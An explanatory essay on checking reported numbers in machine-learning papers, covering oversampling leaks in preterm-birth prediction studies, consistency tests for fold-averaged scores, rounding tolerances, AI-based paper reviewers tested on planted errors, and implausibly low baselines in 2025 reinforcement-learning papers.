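Tests for a single confusion matrix can raise false alarms when scores are averaged over folds. Such averages are common in medicine, where datasets are often too small for a separate test set. One example is research on predicting premature birth, in which many papers reported almost perfect results that later proved to be wrong.

The predictions use electrohysterograms, recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus made with electrodes on the abdomen. The usual dataset is PhysioNet's *Term-Preterm EHG Database* (2012), which has one half-hour recording from each of 300 pregnancies. A hospital in Ljubljana made the recordings at regular check-ups, around the 22nd or 32nd week. Of the 300 births, 262 were at term and 38 were premature.

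### The oversampling leak

With so few premature births, a classifier can learn to predict "term" almost every time. Many authors therefore *oversample*, generating artificial examples of the rarer class until the two classes are about the same size. The best-known method, SMOTE, creates each artificial example by mixing two similar real ones.

Oversampling is harmless if the authors split the data first and then add artificial examples only to the training set. If they oversample first, artificial examples made from test recordings can end up in the training set, while others end up in the test set, close to the training recordings they came from. The classifier then gets high scores by recognizing near-copies.

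Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how much oversampling before splitting the data can inflate the AUC. They generated 10,000 random points and randomly labelled 10% of them positive, so the AUC should have been about 0.5. It was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.95 when they applied it before.

Vandewiele and colleagues also found 24 machine-learning studies that used the Ljubljana recordings, and considered the method sound in only three. Eleven seemed to have oversampled before splitting the data. They rebuilt all 11, filling in missing details in whatever way gave the best results. When they oversampled before the split, they came within five percentage points of every reported score. When they oversampled after it, the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.62. The table shows the six papers that reported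 an AUC for all recordings.

| Reported AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
| 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

This is strong evidence about the 11 papers as a group, but slightly weaker evidence about any single paper, because the rebuilt version may differ from the original.

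As in defect prediction, accuracy is a poor measure here because one class is rare. Vandewiele and colleagues point out that always predicting "term" would be 87.25% accurate. They had discarded two of the 300 recordings for being too short, and 260 out of 298 is 87.25%, a percentage that no count out of 300 can give. One of the three sound studies used only the 138 later recordings and reported an accuracy of 0.89, which is 123 correct predictions, compared with 119 for always predicting "term".

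### Averages over folds and pooled counts

Rebuilding 11 papers is a lot of work, and György Kovács, who took part in it, later looked for a way to detect the same mistake from the published scores alone. This is difficult because authors can combine the folds in two ways. They can calculate each score for every fold and average the results, or add up the counts from all folds and calculate each score once. Fazekas and Kovács call the first the *mean of scores* and the second the *score of means*.

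The two can differ considerably. Suppose a dataset has 10 positives and 30 negatives, and a random split into two folds of 20 puts 2 positives in one fold and 8 in the other.

| | Positives found | Negatives labelled correctly | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 1 of 2 | 18 of 18 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.667 |
| Fold 2 | 8 of 8 | 9 of 12 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.842 |
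| Mean of scores | | | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.900 | 0.754 |
| Pooled counts | 9 of 10 | 27 of 30 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.818 |

The single-matrix test still works for pooled counts. If the authors repeated the cross-validation, the checker multiplies the dataset's totals by the number of repetitions.

The same test would wrongly reject the averaged scores in the third row. A sensitivity of 0.750 would require 7.5 of the 10 positives. The average accuracy is also higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, which can't happen with a single matrix. (Fold averaging doesn't excuse the skin-lesion paper with the same pattern, the most striking case in Fazekas and Kovács's third medical application, because that paper used a fixed test set.)

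Averaging over folds changes the sensitivity and specificity here, unlike in the defect-prediction example, because the positives are unevenly spread across the folds. Authors often don't say whether they averaged, so a checker has to try both methods before calling the scores impossible.

### Replacing the list with a linear programme

In principle, a checker could list every possible combination of fold results. In the example, fold 1 has 3 × 19 = 57 possible confusion matrices and fold 2 has 9 × 13 = 117, which makes 57 × 117 = 6,669 combinations. But each additional fold multiplies the total. For the 300 recordings in five folds, with the premature births spread as evenly as possible, there are about 20 trillion combinations.

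Fazekas and Kovács avoid the list by writing the question as a set of inequalities. Let fold *i* have *pᵢ* positives and *nᵢ* negatives, of which the classifier labels *tpᵢ* and *tnᵢ* correctly. With *k* folds and a rounding margin ε, the conditions are:

- sensitivity − ε ≤ (1/k) × Σ tpᵢ/pᵢ ≤ sensitivity + ε
- specificity − ε ≤ (1/k) × Σ tnᵢ/nᵢ ≤ specificity + ε
- accuracy − ε ≤ (1/k) × Σ (tpᵢ + tnᵢ)/(pᵢ + nᵢ) ≤ accuracy + ε
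- every tpᵢ is a whole number from 0 to pᵢ, and every tnᵢ a whole number from 0 to nᵢ

The fold sizes are known, so each average is a sum of unknown counts, each multiplied by a fixed number. This makes the problem an *integer linear programme*. The check only needs to establish whether any solution exists, whereas such programmes are normally used to find the best one.

The two-fold example is small enough to solve by hand. An average sensitivity of 0.750 means that tp₁/2 + tp₂/8 = 1.5, so the correctly identified positives in the two folds must be either 1 and 8 or 2 and 4. An average specificity of 0.875 means that the correctly identified negatives must be either 18 and 9 or 15 and 11. The total number of correct answers is therefore 36, 35, 33 or 32. An accuracy of 0.900 requires 36, so the scores are consistent and the table shows the only solution. If the paper had reported an accuracy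 of 0.925, which requires 37, the scores would be inconsistent.

For larger problems, a solver typically starts by allowing fractions, which makes the problem much easier. If there is no solution even with fractions, the scores are impossible. Otherwise, the solver picks a count that came out as a fraction, say 3.4, and considers "at most 3" and "at least 4" as separate cases. It keeps splitting cases this way until it finds a whole-number solution or has ruled out every case. This can take very long, but five to ten folds involve only 10 to 20 unknowns, which is usually manageable.

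Authors sometimes also report their best and worst folds. These can be added as further inequalities, which makes the test stricter.

### Why F1 is harder

The linear programme covers four scores: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It can't handle F1 or precision because their denominators contain the unknown numbers of true and false positives. An average of such fractions isn't linear, and there is no efficient exact method for non-linear problems of this kind in general. An approximate answer wouldn't help, because the test has to prove that no solution exists.

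A cross-validated F1 is also ambiguous. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, describe a text classifier tested in four folds on 1,504 documents, only 15 of them positive. Its F1 is 58% from pooled counts, 69% as an average over the folds, and 73% if calculated from the average precision and average recall. In another example, the classifier flagged nothing in one fold, so its precision there was undefined. The average F1 is 67% if the software counts that fold as zero and 89% if it skips the fold. Forman and Scholz found that most papers don't specify their method, so anyone checking an averaged F1 would have to consider all of these calculations.

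### When the fold layout is unknown

The inequalities require the number of positives and negatives in each fold, which papers rarely give. If the authors used *stratified* folds, which spread each class as evenly as possible, the checker can calculate these numbers. With five stratified folds of the 300 recordings, three folds would have 8 premature births and 52 term births, and two would have 7 and 53.

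If the paper doesn't mention stratification, the checker has to test every possible layout. Fazekas and Kovács generate the layouts by listing all the ways to divide the positives among the folds, ignoring fold order, and then filling each fold with negatives. If the paper reports sensitivity, every fold must contain at least one positive, because sensitivity is undefined for a fold without positives.

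For the dataset with 10 positives in two folds of 20, there are five layouts: 5 and 5, 6 and 4, 7 and 3, 8 and 2, and 9 and 1. Only the layout with 8 and 2 can produce the three averages in the table, but the scores pass because one suitable layout is enough.

The number of layouts grows quickly with the number of positives. There are 918 for the 300 recordings in five folds, which a computer can easily test. Each additional layout makes wrong scores more likely to pass, so the test is stronger when authors describe their folds.

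### The test on one of the 11 papers

Fazekas and Kovács give the result of their test for only one of the 11 papers. That paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 for five-fold cross-validation. It mentioned using oversampling to increase the number of premature births from 38 to 244, but didn't make clear whether the 206 artificial examples were used only for training or also for testing.

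The scores were inconsistent with all 918 layouts of the original data, so five-fold cross-validation on the 300 real recordings could not have produced them. A granularity check alone would have shown this. Five equal folds have 60 recordings each, so the average accuracy must be a multiple of 1/300 whatever the layout. With 283 correct predictions it would be 0.9433, and with 284 it would be 0.9467.

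Fazekas and Kovács repeated the test with 244 positives to find out what the authors had probably done. There are about 2.6 million possible layouts with that many positives, and the 962nd one they tried fitted the scores.

A random split would practically never produce that layout, in which one fold has 1 premature and 101 term births and another has 100 premature births and 1 at term. The layout gives a sensitivity of 0.9138 and a specificity of 0.9732, so it passes only because Fazekas and Kovács allowed for reported scores that were rounded up or truncated.

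Pooled counts provide a much simpler explanation:

| | Reported | Pooled counts with 244 positives | Nearest values with 38 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.9139 | 223/244 = 0.9139 | 0.8947 or 0.9211 |
| Specificity | 0.9733 | 255/262 = 0.9733 | 0.9733 |
| Accuracy | 0.9447 | 478/506 = 0.9447 | 0.9433 or 0.9467 |

The formula that showed which retinal pixels authors had counted gives the same answer. The three scores imply that about 48% of the test cases were positive. That matches the oversampled data, where the share is 244/506, or 48.2%, but not the real recordings, where it is only 12.7%. The test data therefore almost certainly included the artificial examples. The checkers took the number 244 from the paper, so they didn't choose it to fit the scores.

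Vandewiele and colleagues list an accuracy of 97.1% for the same paper, presumably from another of its experiments. For three more of the 11 papers, they list accuracies of 83.0%, 95.5% and 96.25%. If each of the 300 recordings was tested once, in equal folds, only 83.0% is possible (249 correct predictions). The other two and the 97.1% would need another explanation, such as artificial test examples or an average over repeated runs.

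### Leaks that pass the test

Kovács and Fazekas are too optimistic when they suggest in *mlscorecheck* that testing the reported scores can replace rebuilding all 11 papers. For seven of the 11, Vandewiele and colleagues compare AUCs, which the test doesn't cover. The package's ready-made check for this dataset, described in mlscorecheck's *Preterm delivery prediction from electrohysterogram signals (TPEHG dataset)*, uses the same single paper as its example.

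The test can also miss leaks when it does apply. Fazekas and Kovács simulated 1,000 experiments on data oversampled to 262 examples of each class, then tested the scores as if they came from the original recordings. The test detected the mismatch in 71% of cases when scores had four decimals, and less often when they had fewer.

The 71% is surprisingly low. Even with the wider rounding margin, only about 7% of four-decimal accuracies are close enough to a multiple of 1/300 to pass. Checking accuracy alone should therefore have caught about 93% of the simulated experiments, so the simulation probably differed from its description.

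No arithmetic check can detect the leak if the authors calculated their scores only from real recordings. Suppose they oversample all 300 recordings, split the data, train on real and artificial examples, and test only on real ones. The classifier has still seen near-copies of the test recordings. If it recognizes 36 of the 38 premature births and 257 of the 262 term births, the pooled sensitivity is 0.9474, the specificity 0.9809 and the accuracy 0.9767. These scores are consistent with the dataset, but the leak makes them far too high.

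The same applies to other leaks. Vandewiele and colleagues warn about two studies that cut the recordings into shorter segments. If segments of one recording end up in both the training and test data, the classifier can recognize the patient, but the scores are still correct fractions of the number of segments. mlscorecheck's *Introduction* acknowledges that passing the test doesn't guarantee that the authors followed the assumed procedure.

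A reader could still be suspicious of a sensitivity of 0.9474 on this dataset, because Vandewiele and colleagues never got an AUC above 0.66 with the methods of the 11 papers, even after tuning the oversampling. But this comparison is only a plausibility check, since a better method could in principle do much better. To confirm a leak of this kind, somebody has to read the code or rebuild the experiment.

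## Totals, averages and percentages: automatic checking of whole papers

Arithmetic checks, such as recomputing an average or a gain over a baseline, don't use the size of the test set, so they still work on large benchmarks where a granularity check is useless. They are also simple enough for software to run on whole papers. The hard parts are deciding how large a mismatch rounding can explain and making sure the software reads the paper correctly.

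### How much rounding can explain

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers find errors planted in papers. One model found 25 of 45 numerical errors in machine-learning papers (55.6%) with a short prompt and 38 (84.4%) with a long one. A later table gives the gain as 28.9 points, but subtracting the printed percentages gives 28.8. All three printed numbers are correct, because the gain is 13 of 45 errors, or 28.89 points, and the discrepancy comes from rounding the two percentages before subtracting.

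Authors normally calculate from unrounded scores and round at the end. A reader has only the rounded cells. Each cell can be off by up to half a unit in the last digit, and so can the printed result. If all the numbers have the same number of decimals, rounding can explain the following gaps between a printed result and one recomputed from the cells.

| Printed result | Largest gap, in units of the last digit |
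|---|---|
| Average of any number of cells | 1 |
| Difference between two cells | 1.5 |
| Total of k cells | (k + 1)/2 |
| Exactly 100%, as the sum of k percentages | k/2 |

The limit for an average doesn't grow with the number of cells, because dividing by that number also divides the combined rounding error. The gap for a difference is always a whole number of units, so a gap of one unit passes and a gap of two fails. Totals are harder to check because rounding errors add up, and a total of ten rounded cells can be off by five units. For example, six equal shares printed as 17% each add up to 102%. Counts aren't rounded, so a total of counts has to match exactly.

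Relative changes need the widest margins. If an error rate falls from 4.0% to 3.0%, the obvious reduction is 25%. But the first rate could be anything from 3.95% to 4.05% and the second anything from 2.95% to 3.05%, so the true reduction could be anything from 22.8% to 27.2%. In general, if the printed rates are *a* and *b* and each can be off by δ, the reduction lies between

1 − (b + δ)/(a − δ) and 1 − (b − δ)/(a + δ)

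If an error rate falls from 40.0% to 30.0%, with both figures rounded to one decimal place, the relative reduction must be between about 24.8% and 25.2%. This range is wider when error rates are small, so the check is weakest on benchmarks that models have nearly solved.

### Other innocent mismatches

A reported average can also differ from the simple average of its row because it is weighted. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a language model to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. The model flagged an average of 4.49 mistakes per paper at the conference ICLR, 4.68 at NeurIPS and 5.28 in the journal TMLR, and 4.66 overall. Weighting the three averages by the number of papers sampled (1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from TMLR) gives 4.65, which is within rounding of 4.66. A check that used the simple average, 4.82, would wrongly flag the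 overall figure as an error.

Sometimes the average covers columns that the table omits. A checker who knows how many are missing can work out what the missing scores would have to average. If five printed scores average 60.0 and the paper gives an average of 68.0 over six benchmarks, the sixth score would have to be 108, which is impossible for a percentage.

Averages of percentages cause similar confusion. Suppose a method cuts the error from 4.0% to 2.0% on one dataset and from 10.0% to 9.0% on another. The reductions are 50% and 10%, which average 30%, but the average error falls from 7.0% to 5.5%, a 21% reduction. Authors can reasonably report either number, so a checker has to try both before flagging the reported one as wrong.

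### How Skepthical checks numbers

Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer, Skepthical, which uses several language models and has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numerics and general issues. The numerics module uses models to find the numbers and ordinary code to do the arithmetic:

1. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read the PDF independently and list numerical statements to check. For each one, they choose one of eleven kinds of check and quote at least eight consecutive words that include the number.
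2. A program keeps only the statements for which both models gave the same quotation, number and kind of check.
3. A third model sees the quotation but not the extracted number, and reports which number it reads there. If the two differ, Skepthical drops the statement.
4. A fixed Python function for that kind of check does the arithmetic, and a fixed rule grades the size of any discrepancy.

Four of the eleven kinds cover sums: row totals, column totals, other stated totals and percentages that should add up to 100. Four more cover differences, ratios, rounded values and percentages of a stated quantity. The other three compare numbers that should be equal, such as repeated sample sizes, repeated constants, or results given in both the abstract and the body. None of the eleven covers averages or granularity.

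The second and third steps guard against misreadings, but they also set aside every statement that only one model extracted. GPT-5.5 therefore reads the whole paper once more, looking for contradictions between distant passages and for errors that both extractors missed. Skepthical marks these findings as not verified by code.

### The planted errors

The benchmark uses 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July. Each paper has a clean copy and three copies with four planted errors each, one for each of Skepthical's four modules. Across the three copies, each type of error appears in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematics errors, so there are 357 planted errors instead of 360, including 45 numerical errors in each field.

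Language models wrote the errors, which range from subtle to blatant. In a subtle one, the abstract gives the upper end of a range as 0.35, while the body still has 0.34. A clear one changes a computing time from 4 to 6 minutes where the paper reports a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours, although 13 hours divided by 6 minutes is only 130. A blatant one puts 40% of cases in one group and "the remaining 75%" in the other.

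Some planted errors are unfair tests. In another subtle example, the planted error lowers a table's galaxy count from 47,279 to 47,269, and the evidence against it is the abstract's total of about 290,000 galaxies. A total rounded to the nearest ten thousand can't reveal a change of ten. A reviewer could catch this error only if the paper printed the exact number elsewhere.

A panel of three language models decided whether each review had identified each error. To test the panel, one of the researchers judged the reviews of a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

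### Detection rates

Skepthical found 41 of the 45 numerical errors in the machine-learning papers (91.1%). The table shows the rates for three single models and for Claude Code, a coding agent that also ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could write and run scripts.

| Reviewer | One-sentence prompt | 471-word prompt | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.6% | 79.5% | 84.4% |
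| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The one-sentence prompt asked only for a referee report. The 471-word prompt named the kinds of error to look for, including numerical inconsistencies, and gave brief examples. The full instructions were the ones Skepthical's own models receive. Telling a model to check the numbers accounted for most of the improvement. Gemini went from finding 2 errors to finding 29, so its low score with the one-sentence prompt is weak evidence about its ability to do arithmetic.

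Small differences in the table mean little, because a single error changes a rate by 2.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5's best result is only two errors ahead of Skepthical's. The rates also pass a granularity check, except for one of 79.5%, which is impossible for 45 errors but equals 35 of 44. That configuration's rates for the other three error types also fit 44, so one of its reviews is probably missing.

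Systems that found more errors often raised more false alarms. On the clean machine-learning papers, the panel judged 4.0% of Skepthical's 99 flags to be false. The rate was 6.8% for Claude Code with the full instructions, 13.0% for GPT-5.5 with the same instructions and 21.4% for GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt. These rates cover all four types of error. Half of the false positives were flags about mathematics, so the rate for flags about numbers was presumably lower.

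Running code helped in astrophysics but made little difference in machine learning. With the full instructions, Claude found 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers in a single reading and 91.1% as a coding agent. In the machine-learning papers, the agent found one more error than the single reading did. The agent also had to be told to calculate. In astrophysics, it wrote 21 scripts with the full instructions and none with the one-sentence prompt, although it had the same tools.

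Skepthical found 36 of the 45 numerical errors in astrophysics, fewer than the coding agent. Its numerics module identified 27 of those 36, and the other nine appeared elsewhere in its reviews. The errors that the module missed were in statements it had never selected for checking, so better arithmetic would not have caught them.

### Fixed code and model judgment

In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), He, Liu and Chen compare code and models once the selection is done. For each claim, their software, ARATest, needs a declaration of which table cells to compare, which datasets the claim covers and what relation must hold. In their tests, language models wrote and reviewed the declarations. Fixed code then decides whether the claim holds, fails or can't be settled from the printed digits.

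He and colleagues planted 553 faults in the tables of two machine-learning papers. Each fault changed one or two cells so that a claim of the form "method A beats method B on these datasets" was no longer true. The code found all 553. A language model given the same declarations and data found 342 (62%), and the same model with a calculator found 319 (58%). None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 correct sets of data.

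The test strongly favours the code, because the tables were already machine-readable and the declarations were assumed to be right. The scoring also counted a miss when the model correctly rejected a claim but pointed to a different failed comparison, which accounts for 127 of the 211 misses by the model without a calculator. The calculator result is weak evidence on whether calculators help, because the model used the calculator in only 44 of 504 first attempts, and 37 of those then hit an input length limit.

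The model was still unreliable in ways that the code was not. It accepted one claim despite a score of 84.75 against 84.77. When He and colleagues repeated each check five times, the model gave the same verdict every time in only 396 of 504 cases without a calculator and 259 with one. Fixed code always gives the same answer for the same input, and anyone can rerun it.

The study also shows that a check with wide tolerances can miss faults. Comparing two scores needs almost no tolerance, because rounding never reverses their order. He and colleagues tried wider margins on 24 of the faults. When the code allowed gaps of up to two units in the last digit, it found only the six faults in which two cells had been swapped. Widening the margin had no benefit, because the narrow one had caused no false alarms.

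### Errors that authors made

ARATest also found errors that nobody had planted. He and colleagues took 243 claims from 33 papers and research projects, but could turn only 54 of them into faithful declarations with data to check. Of those, 32 held, 8 failed and 14 were undecided. Seven of the undecided claims depended on digits that the authors had rounded away. For example, a gain of 21.8 points from 57.3 to 79.1 is consistent with the table, but the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9. ARATest reports that a claim holds only if rounding can't change the answer.

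In two of the eight failures, a sentence contradicted the paper's own table. *APT* (Zhao, Hajishirzi and Cao, 2024) states that its method trains a model 8.4 times faster than a rival. The printed training times are 5,128.3 and 592.1, and their ratio is between 8.660 and 8.662 after allowing for rounding. The 8.4 matches a table in an earlier version of the paper, so the sentence was apparently not updated with the table. *Semantic Self-Consistency* (Knappe, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of 3.14 points, but the average calculated from its table is 2.44. The 3.14 is the average for another method in the same paper. Both teams confirmed the errors. Neither reported number appears in the table it contradicts, so a reader would have to redo the calculation to notice the error.

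Bianchi and colleagues searched for mistakes on a much larger scale, using one copy of GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in each paper and a second to try to remove false alarms. They then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They were judging their own system, and they had chosen papers with at least one flag that the system rated as serious, so the precision may differ for other papers.

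It is unclear how many of the mistakes were numerical, because the categories describe where a mistake appears. Mathematics and formulas account for 54.0% of all flags, text for 31.4%, tables and figures for 9.3% and cross-references for 5.3%. The tables and figures category works out to about 0.4 flags per paper, but it includes wrong captions. Other categories also include numerical mistakes. For example, one paper said a dataset of 0.3 million pairs had 30 million, and that mistake is classified under text.

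The number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 to 5.9 at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025, and from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Bianchi and colleagues give the NeurIPS increase as 55.3%, although the rounded averages are consistent with any increase from 51.9% to 58.7%. Part of the rise might come from longer files, because NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main PDF, but the number also rose when the system read only the first ten pages. The researchers didn't measure precision separately for each year, so the trend is good evidence that the system flags more in newer papers but weaker evidence that authors make more mistakes.

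*To Err Is Human* misdescribes a percentage in its abstract. According to the abstract, the system proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. According to the body, it proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. The 75.8% is therefore the share of proposed fixes that were correct, while the share of all 240 mistakes is 65.4%. The division is right, so a checker would notice the error only by comparing the wording in the abstract and the body.

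Some errors leave no contradiction in the paper. If someone calculates an average from a wrongly copied result, for example, only the original output reveals the mistake. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that writes scripts to regenerate published tables from the authors' code and data. It found 20 mismatches in 13 software-engineering papers, 57% of those examined, even though all 13 had earned a conference badge for reusable materials. Four were rounding errors, and the authors confirmed 14 of the other 16.

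### What planted errors can't show

Researchers plant errors because nobody has a complete list of the real ones. Without such a list, as *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) points out for data collected from scientific papers, researchers can't directly measure what share of wrong values a detector finds. But the measured share depends heavily on what the researchers plant. The numerical errors in the Skepthical benchmark mostly contradict another number in the same paper. *FLAWS* (2025) instead used 713 errors designed to invalidate a paper's main claims, and the best model, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a detection rate of 27% for its own small model on 115 papers with altered findings, results or conclusions, and lists overlooked numerical inconsistencies among the main causes of failure.

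Real slips may also look different from planted ones. *TableVision* (2026) examines historical tables with printed column totals. In 118 columns, two independent readings agreed, but the numbers didn't add up to the printed total. One wrong digit or two swapped digits could explain 112 of these cases. Errors as obvious as two shares that add up to 115% are probably much rarer, and Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally.

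The failed sums in *TableVision* give some indication of which number is wrong, but they don't identify it. In one column, the 24 rows add up to 20, but the printed total is 21. If every printed number is equally likely to be wrong, the odds are 24 to 1 that the mistake is in a row rather than the total.

Detection rates for planted errors are an even weaker guide to how well checks detect invented results. A planted error changes one number but leaves the correct one elsewhere in the paper, so the two contradict each other. A wholly invented table, like an invented set of runs, can be fully consistent. In practice, invented tables are often less consistent than that, and *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) finds that differences between neighbouring cells are consistent with one another more often in tables by human authors than in AI-fabricated ones.

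### Reading the table correctly

Before software can check a table, it has to extract the numbers from a PDF and match each one to its row and column. One wrong character can make a correct paper appear to contain an error. *Beyond String Matching* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) gives an example in which a program reads 1.12 as 112 and −2.8 as 2.8. The −2.8 is the difference between printed scores of 76.5 and 79.3, so an arithmetic check using the misread value would report a mistake that isn't in the paper.

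Horn and Keuper tested 21 extraction programs on 451 tables and found large differences in quality. They also show that the usual measures of extraction quality hardly register errors such as a lost decimal point, because they count how much of the text and layout differs. That error changes one character, while a harmless change to the format of the column headings can change dozens. The usual measure had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.93 for scores from a language model. A program that scores well on the usual measure may therefore be unsuitable for arithmetic checks.

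Misplaced headings are more dangerous than wrong digits because every number is still correct. Automatic conversion of the paper, not the paper itself, caused four of the eight failed claims in ARATest's search. In one case, the conversion had swapped the headings for average and final accuracy, which made a true claim look false. After He and colleagues corrected the headings, all 42 comparisons held.

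Other false alarms have equally simple causes. Bianchi and colleagues describe a correct formula that their system flagged because the text recognition had dropped a square root. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes software that blanks any table entry it can't trace to a measured value. The software mishandled the commas in large numbers and printed 13,365,000 as "13,---,000". This bug damaged 24 correct values in one paper before the developers fixed it.

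Arithmetic can also help find reading errors. In *TableVision*, failed column sums and repeated readings led to the correction of 15 misread cells and one misread total. A checker who finds a failed sum should therefore look at the original page before blaming the authors. When a preprint comes with its LaTeX source, taking the numbers from there avoids most misread digits, although software can still attach a number to the wrong heading.

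## Gains too large to believe: reinforcement-learning papers and GPU kernels

A result can pass every consistency check and still fail a plausibility check, which compares it with outside knowledge. In 2025, plausibility checks cast doubt on several popular papers about training language models and on an AI system that supposedly wrote very fast programs for graphics processors.

### Seven papers with low baselines

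In reinforcement learning, a language model answers practice questions, and the training program makes answers that earn a reward more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the spring of 2025, several papers reported large gains from much less informative rewards:

- Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave out rewards at random. The MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.
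- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a smaller model on a single question and doubled its score.
- Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, and Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used no correct answers at all. They rewarded the model's confidence, which the first team measured as "self-certainty" and the second as low entropy.

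In an essay later that year, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers. The seven included these four, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They compared each paper's baseline, the model's score before training, with official scores or standardized evaluations. Most baselines were far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the untrained model's known score.

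The table shows this comparison for the first four papers. The known baselines for MATH-500 come from Hochlehnert and colleagues, and those for GSM8K come from the developers' *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). All the models are from the Qwen2.5 family. The apparent gain is the final score minus the reported baseline, and the remaining gain is the final score minus the known baseline.

| Reward | Model | Benchmark | Reported baseline | Known baseline | Final score | Apparent gain | Remaining gain |
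|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct answers | Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Correct answer, one question | Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Self-certainty | 3B | GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-certainty | 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 2.6 |
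| Low entropy | 7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 82.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The 0.2% baseline doesn't measure the model's arithmetic ability. Zhao and colleagues report that the model produced repetitive text before training. The model's developers got 68.5% from it by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model without such examples to an untrained one with them isn't entirely fair, but argue that a model with better reasoning should still beat a gain that requires no training.

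The low-entropy paper's baselines are fine, at least in the June 2025 version. For example, it reports 95.6% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, close to the 95.2% in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). But the text still describes the Math models' initial scores as "zero or near zero", although the lowest in the table is 9.2%. That sentence was probably written for an earlier table with much lower baselines.

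This paper's gains also warrant caution because, on every benchmark except GSM8K, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the models on the test questions, without the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate training questions, five of the six models gained 1.1 points or less.

### Could the gap be chance?

The two baselines for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, 49.4% and 64.3%, are too far apart for chance to explain. If the answers are independent, an accuracy *a* on N questions has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/N). With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.24 points for 49.4% and 2.14 points for 64.3%. The standard error of the difference is √(2.24² + 2.14²), or 3.10 points, so the gap of 14.9 points is 4.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than twice in a million comparisons.

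This understates the case, because the formula allows for chance variation in which questions are chosen, but both groups used the same 500. Only randomness in the model's answers could make the scores differ by chance. The standard deviation over three runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues was 0.5 points, so the two groups must have tested the model differently.

The earlier checks find two much smaller problems in the same paper, but they don't detect that the baseline is 15 points too low. A gain of 29.1 points is impossible if both scores come from a single pass over 500 questions, since the scores, and therefore the difference between them, would be multiples of 0.2. Shao and colleagues probably got this figure by smoothing their training curves. Their preprint also gives the same three gains (13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points) for AMC as for MATH-500, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

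### The objection to the comparison

A reader of the essay who checked this example raised two objections. The first was that 49% seemed believable for the untrained model, because the developers' own report gives only 55.4%, even with four worked examples in the prompt. The essay's authors replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test set, so it isn't comparable with a MATH-500 score, and that two other papers had measured about 64% on MATH-500.

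The second, more serious objection is that a better evaluation set-up might raise the trained model's score by 15 points too, which would leave the gain as large as reported. To find out, somebody would have to test both models in the same set-up.

The authors agreed that this would be ideal, but as far as they knew, none of the papers had released its trained models. They said they were mainly making the narrower point that if different prompts or settings can produce a similar improvement, it is doubtful that training improved the model's reasoning. The reader suggested that the papers might be right but gave too little evidence for their conclusions, and the authors accepted this.

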